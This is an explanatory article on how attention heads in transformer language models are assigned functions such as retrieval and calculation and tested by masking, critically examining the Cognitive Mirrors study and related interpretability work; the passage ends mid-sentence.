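# Do retrieval heads support inference in transformers? What masking attention heads can show

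## Attention heads, reasoning steps and the question of dependence

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's large language models. Its layers contain many small units, called attention heads, which run in parallel and carry information from one part of a text to another. Nobody assigns functions to heads before training, but researchers have found that some heads have recognisable functions afterwards. Some pick out the object of a verb, while others, known as retrieval heads, find a fact in the prompt and carry it to the answer. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, sorted heads into "low-level" functions such as retrieval and "high-order" functions such as calculation and inference. They then switched off low-level heads and scored the later reasoning steps to test whether high-order functions depend on low-level ones.

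One of their test questions will serve as an example throughout. A year's subscription to a newspaper normally costs $80 but is discounted by 45%. What is the discounted price? To answer, a model must find the price and the discount in the text (retrieval), then work out that 45% of $80 is $36 and subtract to get $44 (calculation). The question is whether the heads that do the calculation use the output of the heads that find the two numbers.

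### What an attention head reads and writes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through the layers in order, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself.

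A layer has two parts. The attention part holds the heads, and the feedforward block is a small network that works on each token position separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, write a layer as two additions. With x for the residual stream and n heads in the layer:

x′ = x + head₁(x) + head₂(x) + … + headₙ(x)

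x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

A head computes its own term in this sum as follows. At every position it multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what sort of information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what sort of information the position has to offer, and the value is the information that the head would carry away. The head compares the query at position i with the key at each position j up to and including i by taking their dot product, and a function called the softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1:

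αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

(Implementations also divide the dot products by a constant.) The head then averages the values, using these numbers as weights, to get rᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. A fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, converts rᵢ back to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result at position i. The queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head moves and in what form it arrives.

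Suppose the model has written "The normal price is $" and has to produce the next token. In an idealised retrieval head, the query at the dollar sign matches the key at the "80" in the question, so that token gets nearly all the attention weight. Its value holds the identity of the number, which the output matrix writes into the residual stream at the dollar sign. This makes "80" a more probable next token.

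The heads in one layer all read the same input and add their results in parallel, so a head can use another head's output only if that other head is in a lower layer. Even then, it may not use it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single head works in a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream itself can have thousands. Two heads can easily use separate subspaces and never interact. Finding calculation heads above retrieval heads in a model would therefore not show that the calculation heads read anything the retrieval heads wrote.

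### One forward pass and a written chain of thought

A forward pass runs the text through all the layers once and produces one next token. To write a sentence, the model appends that token to the text and runs another pass, repeating this for each token. Within a pass, information can move from earlier tokens to later ones, but only upward through the layers. The depth of the network therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can perform in one pass. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers.

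A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. Writing it takes many passes, and each token the model writes enters the next pass at the bottom layer, which gets around the depth limit of a single pass. Once the model has written "the discount is $36", a later pass can use the 36 as input, as if it had been in the question.

Ma and colleagues used a more rigid form of this, splitting each question into an ordered series of subquestions and asking the model these one at a time. Each prompt contained the main question and the earlier subquestions with their answers. The newspaper question has four subquestions: the normal cost, the discount percentage, the discount in dollars and the final price. When the model reaches the third, the prompt contains 80 and 45 in the main question and, if the model answered the first two correctly, again in the earlier answers.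 The model still has to move these numbers, within a forward pass, to the position where it writes "36".

### Why researchers mask heads

Attention weights show where a head draws its information from, but not whether the answer depends on that information. Other heads may carry the same information, or the model may not use it. Masking tests dependence more directly. A researcher scales a head's output to zero, or nearly to zero, and compares the model's answers with those of the intact model. Because the outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, masking one leaves the formulas for the others unchanged. Higher layers, however, then receive a residual stream without that head's usual contribution.

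In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) gave each attention head a switch with the value 1 or 0. If performance drops significantly when the switch is set to 0, they consider the head important. If performance stays about the same, they call the head redundant "given the rest of the model". That qualification matters because a head can contribute to the intact model's performance and still seem redundant when another head can take over its function.

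Research on specialised heads began with much smaller models. By 2018 Raganato and Tiedemann had evaluated single heads for syntax. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found one that linked direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy, though no single head did well at syntax overall. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads of a translation model, retraining the encoder during the process, and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, the usual score for translation quality. The heads with a clear function were removed last. When Michel and colleagues masked the 96 encoder heads of another translation model one at a time, only 8 made a significant difference, and masking half of those improved the translations.

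Newer work still supports the view that some heads are specialized and others redundant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports that, in a simplified mathematical model of attention, many heads can be removed without serious loss until about one remains for each hidden feature in the data. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cautions, based on recent causal studies, that a head's contribution can vary with context and that heads do not always behave as separate modules. If so, a head may serve different functions on different types of question.

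Masking experiments also need a control. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, Ma and colleagues assigned 118 heads to retrieval, more than a tenth of the model's heads. Removing a tenth of almost any network may well make it worse at everything, for reasons unrelated to retrieval. Researchers therefore use a random-head control, in which they mask the same number of randomly chosen heads. Only the damage beyond what this random masking causes counts as evidence about the retrieval heads.

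In this model, masking random heads left about 85% of the answers to retrieval subquestions close to the intact model's, while masking the retrieval heads left about 8%. Comparison with random heads can also suggest that a set of heads may be mislabeled. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the supposed calculation heads mattered less by this measure than random heads did. Masking them left 80% of the calculation answers close to the intact model's, compared with only 70% for random heads.

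However, comparison with a random set of heads is a fairly weak test. If most heads matter little for a given task, as the 2019 experiments suggest, then a random set consists mostly of heads the model can do without. If masking a labelled set does more damage, that set contains heads the task depends on, but the result does not show that those heads do the job their label names.

### Eight functions from cognitive science

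Ma and colleagues work with eight functions, four in each group. Most of the examples below come from three questions in their materials: the newspaper question, "What percent is 120 of 90?" (from their conference slides), and a riddle-like question about what every person talks out of. The examples for syntactic understanding, logical reasoning and inference are illustrations that do not come from the dataset.

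| Function | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Low-level | Finding in the question that the subscription normally costs $80 |
| Knowledge recall | Low-level | Supplying the formula for a percentage, which the question does not give |
| Semantic understanding | Low-level | Seeing that in "What percent is 120 of 90?" the part is 120 and the whole is 90 |
| Syntactic understanding | Low-level | Seeing that in "the dog that chased the cats was tired" it is the dog that was tired |
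| Mathematical calculation | High-order | Working out that 45% of 80 is 36 |
| Logical reasoning | High-order | Concluding from "all metals conduct" and "copper is a metal" that copper conducts |
| Inference | High-order | Gathering from a wet umbrella by the door that it has been raining |
| Decision-making | High-order | Choosing "mouth" from the list of options, once it is clear that people talk with their mouths |

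Ma and colleagues based this division on the study of human thought, citing work in cognitive science by John Anderson and Adele Diamond as their inspiration. They fixed the eight functions before they examined any model. They gave the list, with definitions, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which broke each question into subquestions and attached one label to each. Human annotators checked the labels and changed some. The researchers then looked for heads whose activity was associated with each label. This procedure can show that heads differ in ways that match the eight categories, but it could not have found a ninth category or shown that the model's own divisions are different.

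The boundaries between some categories are also unclear. The instructions to GPT-4o define inference as "drawing conclusions based on existing evidence or information" and logical reasoning as "drawing conclusions based on a set of premises". An annotator probably could not always tell the two apart. Ma and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that real reasoning steps may involve several functions at once and that one head may serve more than one function.

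Other studies divide these functions differently. A companion study of models that take images as well as text, *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025), also uses eight functions and cites the same works by Anderson and Diamond. But it combines finding information in a text and understanding it into one category, and its "math reasoning" category includes logic-based operations as well as arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues, who also start from human cognition, propose four stages: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the context, reasoning, and preparing the expression of an answer. Their stages form a graph with movement back and forth between them, whereas *Cognitive Mirrors* describes a progression from basic processing to complex integration.

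The categories are still useful, since researchers need some vocabulary to sort heads. But the terms "low-level" and "high-order" rank kinds of mental work in people, and they are not evidence that a transformer's heads are ordered this way. The masking experiments have to establish whether such an order exists.

### What dependence between heads would mean

In the newspaper question, the first two subquestions are labeled retrieval and the last two are labeled calculation. The calculations need the numbers from the retrieval steps, regardless of who or what solves the problem. This dependence is also partly a product of how the researchers built the dataset, because they asked GPT-4o for subquestions that depend on one another in sequence. Dependence between the steps does not imply that the heads inside the model depend on one another.

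Several internal arrangements would produce the right answer. In one, a retrieval head writes "80" into the residual stream and a calculation head in a higher layer reads it from there. This would be a computational hierarchy, in which high-order components take the outputs of low-level components as their inputs. In another, the calculation heads' own queries match the numbers in the prompt, so they collect 80 and 45 directly, without using the retrieval heads. The usual labels tend to obscure a third possibility. A head's basic operation is to move information, so the multiplication itself may take place in the feedforward blocks, and a "calculation head" may deliver numbers to them or carry the product away.

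Even if the second arrangement is correct and the two groups of heads are not connected inside the network, masking the retrieval heads could still spoil the calculation through the written steps. The model might answer the first subquestion with the wrong price, which would then be in the prompt when it calculated the discount.

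## How heads are assigned to functions

Before researchers can mask a model's retrieval heads, they have to decide which heads those are. One way is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise from the heads' outputs what kind of step the model is performing. Another is to observe each head during a task where the right behaviour is easy to define, such as copying a phrase from a long text. Ma and colleagues used a probe, while the researchers who named retrieval heads observed the heads' behaviour. The two methods can pick different heads.

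### Building a set of labelled steps

Ma and colleagues began with 750 questions, 150 from each of five existing collections. AQuA and GSM8K contain mathematical word problems, and ECQA contains multiple-choice common-sense questions. CREAK contains claims to judge true or false, and e-SNLI contains pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether one follows from the other. GPT-4o split each question into labelled subquestions, using a worked solution to it.

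Three annotators then judged whether each subquestion was a sensible step towards the answer. If any of them accepted fewer than 60% of a question's subquestions, the researchers dropped the whole question. A second OpenAI model, o4-mini, rechecked the answers, and a person settled any disagreements. The resulting dataset, CogQA, has 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions. To balance the eight functions, the researchers included some questions more than once, with different subquestions each time.

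### From head outputs to a ranking

The language model answers each subquestion in turn, and the researchers record the output of every head at every token of the answer. They ask o4-mini to pick the five tokens that matter most to the answer's meaning, then average each head's output over those tokens. For the answer "The surfboarder needs to be in the water", o4-mini picked "surfboarder", "needs", "be", "in" and "water". If an answer has fewer than five tokens, the researchers use every token, so for the discount in the newspaper question they use only "36".

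The choice of tokens affects which heads rank highest. When Ma and colleagues ranked heads using only the first token of each answer, masking the top 30 retrieval heads left 84% of retrieval answers close to the intact model's, compared with 46% when they used the five chosen tokens. With 50 heads masked, however, ranking by an average over the whole answer led to more damage than ranking by the five tokens.

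The next step adds information about the layer. If x̄ₗₘ is the averaged output of head m in layer l, and x̄ₗ is the mean of these vectors over all the heads in that layer, the input for the head is the two joined end to end:

x̄′ₗₘ = [x̄ₗₘ ; x̄ₗ]

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so each subquestion yields 1,024 of these vectors. The classifier reduces each one to 64 numbers, joins them into a list of 65,536, and passes it through a hidden layer of 512 units. It produces a score for each of the eight functions, and the highest score is its prediction. After training on four fifths of the data, it predicted the right function for 83.73% of the test subquestions. Accuracy for the other five models in the study was between 75.18% and 84.71%. With eight equally common labels, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

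These results are well above chance, but they come from a classifier that uses all the heads at once, so they do not show that any single head reveals the function. They may also be slightly too high. Ma and colleagues say only that they split the data 4:1, and if copies of the same question appeared in both the training and test sets, that would have inflated the results.

To get from the classifier to individual heads, the researchers use a method called gradient times activation. The importance of head j for function c is

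Iⱼ⁽ᶜ⁾ = E[ (∂ŷ_c / ∂x̄ⱼ) · x̄ⱼ ]

Here ŷ_c is the classifier's score for function c, x̄ⱼ is the input from head j, and E is the average over the examples. The derivative measures how much the score would change if the input changed slightly. Multiplying it by the input gives a rough estimate of how much the head contributed to the score. For example, if a head's input were the single number 2 and the retrieval score rose by 0.3 per unit of input, the head's estimated contribution would be 0.6.

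The derivative in this formula runs through the classifier, not the language model, so a high score means that the classifier used that head to recognise the function. The language model may not have used it to produce the answer. The scores may also be somewhat arbitrary among heads that carry similar information. The hidden layer alone has more than 33 million weights, and the researchers trained it on fewer than 3,000 subquestions, so many different settings of the weights could fit the data about equally well.

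Finally, the researchers rank the heads for each function from highest to lowest importance. The curve falls steeply and then flattens, and they keep the heads before the bend, or "elbow". In Llama 3.1 8B this gave the following sets:

| Function | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 118 | 11.5% |
| Knowledge recall | 105 | 10.3% |
| Semantic understanding | 60 | 5.9% |
| Syntactic understanding | 81 | 7.9% |
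| Mathematical calculation | 59 | 5.8% |
| Inference | 139 | 13.6% |
| Logical reasoning | 142 | 13.9% |
| Decision-making | 124 | 12.1% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that differences in these counts reflect how complex each function is. But the counts depend heavily on the cutoff used. With a fixed threshold of 0.01 on the importance score, retrieval has the most heads of any function (6.45% of the total) and inference the fewest (3.42%). With the elbow cutoff, inference has more heads than retrieval. The counts also vary between models in ways that are hard to explain by complexity. For example, semantic understanding has 60 heads in Llama 3.1 8B but 90 in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

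Each set is sparse, as the researchers say, but together the sets amount to 828 labels for 1,024 heads. Either most heads have a function, or many have more than one.

The retrieval heads were mainly in the middle layers, while calculation heads were more common in the higher ones. A hierarchy would need this order, but the order alone does not establish one.

### A separate probe for every head

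The companion study, *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, follows a similar plan with a larger dataset, CogVision. The researchers sampled 2,000 questions about images, had GPT-4.1 split them into steps, and kept 1,409 questions with 5,744 subquestions. Another OpenAI model, o3, checked the answers and disagreed with GPT-4.1 in about 39% of cases, which a human annotator then had to decide.

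In this study there is a separate probe for each combination of head and function. It computes

p = sigmoid(θ · x)

where x is the head's output, again with the layer average attached, and θ is a list of learned weights. The sigmoid function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. To train a probe for inference, say, the researchers use the head's outputs on inference steps as positive examples and an equal number of outputs on other steps as negative ones. They include only steps that the model answered correctly, which Ma and colleagues did not do but mention as a possible improvement. Since the two classes are the same size, guessing would be right half the time. The probe's accuracy serves as the head's importance, and the top 10% of heads for each function become its functional heads.

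Separate probes give a clearer result for each head. If two heads carry the same information about whether a step is a retrieval step, a joint classifier may rely on one and give the other little weight, while separate probes would rate both highly. But the layer average is more of a problem with separate probes. A head whose own output contained nothing useful could still get a high rating, because its probe also receives the average output of its neighbours.

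Because the cut is fixed at 10% of heads, we also can't learn anything about a function from the size of its set. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only about 2% of heads reached 90% accuracy for mathematical reasoning and for high-level vision, and fewer than 1% did for each of the other functions. Most heads in each set are therefore less than 90% accurate.

The rankings hardly changed when the researchers retrained the probes from different random starting points or averaged over one or three tokens instead of five. They changed noticeably when the researchers removed the main question or the earlier steps from the prompt. So the method gives consistent results for a given prompt format, but a head that counts as an inference head in one format may not in another. The heads were also distributed differently than in the text models. Mathematical heads were spread throughout the network, while inference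 heads were more common in higher layers.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the functional heads served more than one function. The vision-language study presents this as evidence that some heads connect several reasoning processes. But if someone drew eight random sets, each with a tenth of the heads, about a third of the heads drawn would be in more than one set by chance. So if the 18% refers to the top-10% sets, the functions share fewer heads than random sets would.

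### Scoring heads by what they copy or attend to

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "retrieval head" in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They identified these heads without a classifier, using a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. They chose needles the model could not know from training, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

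As the model writes each token of its answer, a head gets credit for copying if it meets two conditions. The token that receives most of its attention must lie in the needle, and it must be the same as the token the model is writing. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copied, then

retrieval score of h = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests for each model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% never copied anything. Some heads copied in every test (12 in a version of Llama 2), and weaker heads copied only certain tokens or only in certain contexts.

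In a model with 1,024 heads, 3% to 6% would be roughly 30 to 60 heads, well below the 118 that the probe found in Llama 3.1 8B. This may be partly because defining retrieval as copying is narrow. In the newspaper question, a head scores if it attends to "80" while the model writes "80", but no head can score when the model writes "36", because 36 is not in the question. A head might be fetching the 80 and the 45 for the calculation at that moment, and the score would not count it.

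Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement to copy. Their score measures how much attention a head directs from the question to the passages that are relevant to it:

QRscore(h) = (1/|q|) Σₜ Σₛ A_h(t → s)

Here t runs over the tokens of the question q, s runs over the tokens of the relevant passages, and A_h(t → s) is the head's attention weight from t to s. If a head places, on average, 30% of each question token's attention on the relevant passages, it scores 0.3. The score does not depend on the wording of the answer, and researchers can calculate it before the model generates any text.

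The two scores rank heads quite differently. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that Ma and colleagues studied, they shared only 8 of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64, though chance would give only about 1 and 4. The query-focused score was more consistent across samples of data. When Zhang and colleagues calculated it on three separate samples of 128 questions, any two samples shared 51 to 53 of their top 64 heads. The difference between the scores therefore seems to come much more from the definitions and the type of test data than from the particular examples. Masking the top 32 query-focused heads also did more damage on the needle test than masking the top 32 copying heads, which supports the newer definition.

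### Where a head reads and what it writes

Both of these scores rank a head by its attention pattern alone, but two heads with identical attention patterns can add different information to the residual stream. This may not matter much for literal copying, because the token a head attends to is also the answer. It matters more when the answer is a different token.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, give the example of a text that connects someone called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and a question to which the answer is "Yuki". A useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" but write something that makes "Yuki" more probable. To find such heads, the researchers look at the model's last step. There the model compares the residual stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the dot product, called a logit, is that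 token's raw score. If u is the vector for the correct token, the contribution of a head from position j is

φⱼ = u · (αⱼ W_O vⱼ)

where αⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ the value and W_O the head's output matrix. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but contributes nothing to the logit for "Yuki". Another gives it only 0.08 but contributes 1.3. An attention score would select the first head, and Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) selects the second.

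A head might also make a token more probable wherever it looks, for instance because the token is common. To allow for this, the researchers subtract the contribution from the rest of the text, scaled down to the length of the needle. For a needle of n tokens in a text of N tokens, the score at each answer token is

Σ(needle) φⱼ − [n / (N − n)] · Σ(elsewhere) φⱼ

Each head's score is an average over all the correct answer tokens. In Qwen3-8B, masking the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced the model's result on a test of non-literal retrieval from 0.401 to zero, while masking the top 50 copying heads reduced it to 0.292.

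LOCOS is better suited to finding heads that deliver an answer than heads that supply the information needed to work one out, which limits what it can show about whether calculation depends on retrieval. It measures a head's output as if it went straight to the last step, and ignores what later layers do with it. For example, a head might move the number 80 to the position where the model is about to write "36", and a calculation head or feedforward block might then use the 80. A hierarchy in which calculation depends on retrieval needs heads like this, but LOCOS could score this one zero because its output might do nothing to favour "36" directly.

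Gema and colleagues discuss this assumption and compare LOCOS with activation patching, in which researchers replace a head's activity with its activity on another input and measure the effect on the answer. Most of the top ten heads from each method were in the upper layers, but the two lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma 3 12B. Gema and colleagues recommend treating the top heads as important collectively, rather than treating each head as essential.

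Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) separate reading from writing more directly in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*. They gave models several images at once and asked about one of them, such as the one with a zebra. They call a head a "pointer" if most of the attention it gives to images goes to the right one. To find "writers", they trained a small network on each head's output to pick out the right image from 1,200 candidates. The best pointers pointed to the right image about 87% to 92% of the time, where chance was 18%. Using the best writers' outputs, the network identified the image 47% to 60% of the time, compared with at most about 10% for the median head.

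Across four models, the top 100 pointers and the top 100 writers had only 35 to 47 heads in common. Park and colleagues found that removing heads that were both pointers and writers lowered accuracy most consistently, while removing heads that were only writers had about the same effect as removing random heads.

### What a label guarantees

The result for writer heads matters for *Cognitive Mirrors* because the test for a writer is itself a probe. The outputs of these heads contained enough information to identify the right image, but the models answered about as well without them as without randomly chosen heads. Other heads may have made up for the loss, so the models may normally use this information. Still, the result shows that a head can do well on a probe even when removing it has no noticeable effect on the answer.

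The labels in *Cognitive Mirrors* have the same weakness. A probe can decode a function from the heads' outputs even if the heads don't perform it. The prompt already contains the subquestion when the model writes its answer, and its wording can suggest the function. A subquestion that begins "Based on the options provided, which option..." is very likely to be labeled decision-making, and one that asks for a "discount amount in dollars" is probably a calculation. A head that encoded the type of question, or the fact that the answer was a number, would help a classifier without deciding or calculating anything.

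The vision-language study partly addresses this concern by comparing the phrasing and length of the subquestions. It found that the eight functions overlapped widely, so a probe probably could not succeed on length or a few stock phrases alone. But subtler cues would remain. For example, the answer to a retrieval step usually appears in the prompt, and the answer to a calculation often does not. A head could reflect that difference without having retrieved the number itself.

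Behavioural scores avoid some of these problems because they measure something the head does. A head with a high copying score attends to the right token at the right time, but the score does not establish that the model depends on the head or that the head has no other function.

That last possibility complicates any test of whether inference depends on retrieval. In Llama 3.1 8B, there are 118 retrieval heads and 139 inference heads. If the two sets were independent, the expected number of heads in both would be

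118 × 139 / 1,024 ≈ 16

Masking all the retrieval heads would then also remove about 12% of the inference heads. Inference could get worse for that reason alone, even if no inference head used the output of a retrieval head. For calculation, the expected overlap is about 7 of the 59 heads.

Ma and colleagues do not report the actual overlap. Their two-dimensional map of how similar the rankings for the eight functions are places logical reasoning, inference and decision-making close together, but it does not show how many heads they share. The number could be below 16, since the classifier has to find differences between the functions, or well above 16 if the classifier relies on the same informative heads for many of its decisions.

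The difference matters because a random set of 118 heads would also contain about 16 inference heads. A comparison with random heads would therefore account for an overlap of about 16 heads, but not one of 40 or 50. Masking only the retrieval heads outside the inference set would avoid the problem in either case.

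## How heads are masked, and how the network compensates

With a ranking of heads in hand, a researcher still has to decide what masking a head should involve. Ma and colleagues leave the head's attention pattern alone and multiply the values it carries by a small factor ε, for example 0.001. The head's result at position i becomes

rᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(εvⱼ) = ε Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

so the head adds about a thousandth of its usual output to the residual stream. In the newspaper question, a masked retrieval head at the dollar sign would still direct most of its attention to "80", but almost nothing about the number would reach later layers through that head.

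### What different ablations remove

Multiplying by 0.001 is practically the same as zero ablation, which replaces the head's output with zeros. Two common alternatives are mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a batch of texts, and resample ablation, which substitutes its output on a different text.

Suppose one number in a head's output is 6 when the text contains a price and 4 when it doesn't, and the two kinds of text are equally common. The average is 5. Only the difference from 5 carries information about prices, but later layers may still need the constant 5 to work normally. On a text with a price, zero ablation changes the 6 to 0, which removes both the constant and the information. Mean ablation changes it to 5, which removes only the information. Resample ablation changes it to 4 or leaves it at 6, depending on which text the researcher draws, so it may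 wrongly indicate that there is no price or have no effect. Researchers therefore average over several draws. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 replacement texts in *The Hydra Effect* and found that the effect varied a lot from one to the next.

Researchers can also mask a head's queries instead of its values. If the query is zero, its dot product with every key is zero, and the softmax gives every position the same weight. At the fiftieth token of a prompt, "80" would then get 2% of the weight instead of nearly all of it. The head would still move information, but it could no longer select where the information came from. Masking the queries would hardly change a head that normally spreads its attention evenly, however important its output was.

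| Method | What the head adds to the stream | What later layers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing, or scaling by 0.001 | Nothing, or almost nothing | The information and the constant part |
| Mean ablation | The same vector on every text | Whatever varies between texts |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another text | Information about this text, with possibly misleading information in its place |
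| Masking the queries | An equal-weight average of the values so far | The selection of a source |

All four methods can put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Resample ablation at least substitutes an output that the head really produces, although it may not fit the rest of the residual stream. An average vector may match no real output, but it is usually about the right size. Zeroing is the least natural, since the model was never trained with the head switched off unless its training included switching off parts of the network at random.

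Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured one symptom of this. They removed a head in the last layer of the small model Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where it had contributed most to the right answer. Zeroing the head shortened the residual stream vector on 100% of these tokens, mean ablation did so on 98.75%, and resample ablation on 90.66%. The model rescales the stream according to its length before using it, so a change in length affects everything else in the stream. Zeroing another head in the same layer sometimes raised the score of the correct token, even though that head had been contributing to that token. Rushing and Nanda add that zeroing does not always have such extreme effects.

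### One set of heads under three ablations

The choice of method can change which heads seem important. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* uses the same scaling as *Cognitive Mirrors*, but for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the researchers also tried replacing the heads' outputs. They took the replacement either from a randomly chosen subquestion with a different function or from the average over all the subquestions with that function. These are the percentages of answers that stayed close to the intact model's:

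| Function of the masked heads | Scaling by 0.001 | Random replacement | Mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language knowledge recall | 63% | 24% | 21% |
| Language information extraction | 81% | 57% | 56% |
| Vision knowledge recall | 76% | 65% | 65% |
| Math reasoning | 2% | 17% | 34% |
| Inference | 0% | 14% | 4% |

Most of the losses are large under every method, but the relative importance of the math heads and the language recall heads depends on the method, even though the vision-language study describes these results as consistent. With scaling, the math heads look indispensable and the language recall heads only moderately important. With mean replacement, masking the language recall heads does slightly more damage than masking the math heads.

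The replacement outputs came from other tasks, which may explain part of the difference. For language recall, they came from steps about recognising objects and scenes, and could have given later layers information about that task. The math heads received outputs from visual recall steps. If the math heads' outputs have a large constant part that the model needs for any answer, replacement would preserve some of it and scaling would not. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

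In information extraction, scaling heads and replacing their outputs gave very different results. Another language model judged 63% of answers correct after the information heads were scaled and 59% after random heads were scaled, which suggests that the information heads do nothing special. When the information heads' outputs were replaced, it judged only about 35% correct. A researcher who had used only replacement would probably have concluded that these heads matter, but even that is uncertain because the comparison does not include replacing the outputs of random heads.

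### Masking more and more heads

In progressive masking, the researcher masks the top K heads in a ranking, raises K, and plots performance against it. If the curve falls steeply at the start, performance depends heavily on the highest-ranked heads, and the network cannot readily compensate for their loss. A gradual decline suggests that performance depends on many heads, or that the ranking is only loosely related to their importance. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the masked heads may be irrelevant, others may be compensating for them, or the score may be too crude to detect the damage.

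Ma and colleagues report such curves for Llama 3.1 8B, and Wu and colleagues drew similar ones for their copying heads. The published scores for three sizes of set give an idea of the shape:

| Masked heads | Retrieval answers close to the intact model's | Calculation answers close to the intact model's |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 | 46% | 67% |
| Top 50 | 48% | 70% |
| The full set (118 for retrieval, 59 for calculation) | 8% | 66% |
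| The same number as the full set, chosen at random | 85% | 83% |

For retrieval, masking the first 30 heads loses about half of the answers, and masking the next 20 makes no difference. Masking the remaining 68 does most of the rest of the damage. For calculation, masking 30 heads does as much damage as masking 59. Ma and colleagues conclude that calculation and inference are spread more broadly across the model than retrieval. These numbers would fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a poor ranking of the calculation heads.

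The random set has to be the same size as the functional set. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, randomly masking up to 10% of the heads had little effect, but performance fell sharply beyond about 25%. The vision-language study attributes this to larger random sets beginning to include critical heads. Some of the sets in *Cognitive Mirrors* are not far below 25%. In Yi-1.5-6B, 200 heads, or 19.5% of the total, count as logical reasoning heads. Masking 200 random heads left only 30% of the logical answers close to the originals.

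The random heads should also come from the same layers as the retrieval heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a random set of 118 includes between three and four heads per layer on average. Retrieval heads are concentrated in the middle layers. If 88 of them were in 11 layers, masking them would remove a quarter of the heads in each of those layers, which a random set would almost never do. Masking heads in the middle layers also affects more later layers than masking heads near the top. Part of the gap between 8% and 85% could therefore be due to where the heads are rather than what they do. Ma and colleagues matched the number of heads but do not mention matching their layers.

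A single random set could also include an important head by chance, so it is better to draw several. The vision-language study averages its results over five runs. *Cognitive Mirrors* has no error bars, and its accompanying checklist states that the experiments do not require them.

### Does masking damage the named function?

The simplest way to test the function assigned to a group of heads is to mask those heads and score the steps that need that function. Ma and colleagues compare each answer from the masked model with the intact model's answer. They use BLEU and ROUGE, which measure shared words and phrases, and a third score for similarity in meaning. They count an answer as unaffected if its BLEU score is above 0.8 or if either of the other two scores is above 0.6.

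This measures whether an answer changed, not whether it is right. "The discount is $38" shares three of its four words with "The discount is $36", so its ROUGE score would be about 0.75 and it would count as unaffected. The measure could therefore miss some damage to calculation in particular, at least where the model answers in a sentence rather than with a bare number. A correct answer in different words might also count as affected.

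These are the percentages of unaffected answers in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Function | Random heads masked | Functional heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 84.71% | 8.24% |
| Knowledge recall | 83.84% | 38.38% |
| Semantic understanding | 97.50% | 75.00% |
| Syntactic understanding | 66.17% | 40.00% |
| Mathematical calculation | 83.08% | 66.17% |
| Inference | 70.18% | 52.63% |
| Logical reasoning | 54.69% | 4.69% |
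| Decision-making | 90.91% | 4.55% |

Masking the functional heads did more damage in every row, though the gap for calculation and inference is less than a quarter of the gap for retrieval. Some of the figures must rest on very few answers. For example, the decision-making scores of 90.91% and 4.55% match 20 and 1 correct answers out of 22.

In some models, masking the functional heads affected no more answers than masking random heads. The calculation heads in Llama 3.2 3B mattered less than random ones. In Yi-1.5-6B, masking the calculation heads and masking random heads both left 43.78% of calculation answers unaffected, while masking the recall heads left 41.41% of recall answers unaffected, compared with 38.38% for random heads. In Qwen3-8B, masking the functional heads left 21.88% of logical reasoning answers unaffected, and masking random heads left 20.31%. Ma and colleagues describe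 the effect of random masking as marginal in all the models, but in Qwen3-8B it changed about four fifths of the logical reasoning answers.

Masking the heads for a different function is a stricter control than masking random ones. Ma and colleagues tried this with retrieval and knowledge recall in two models:

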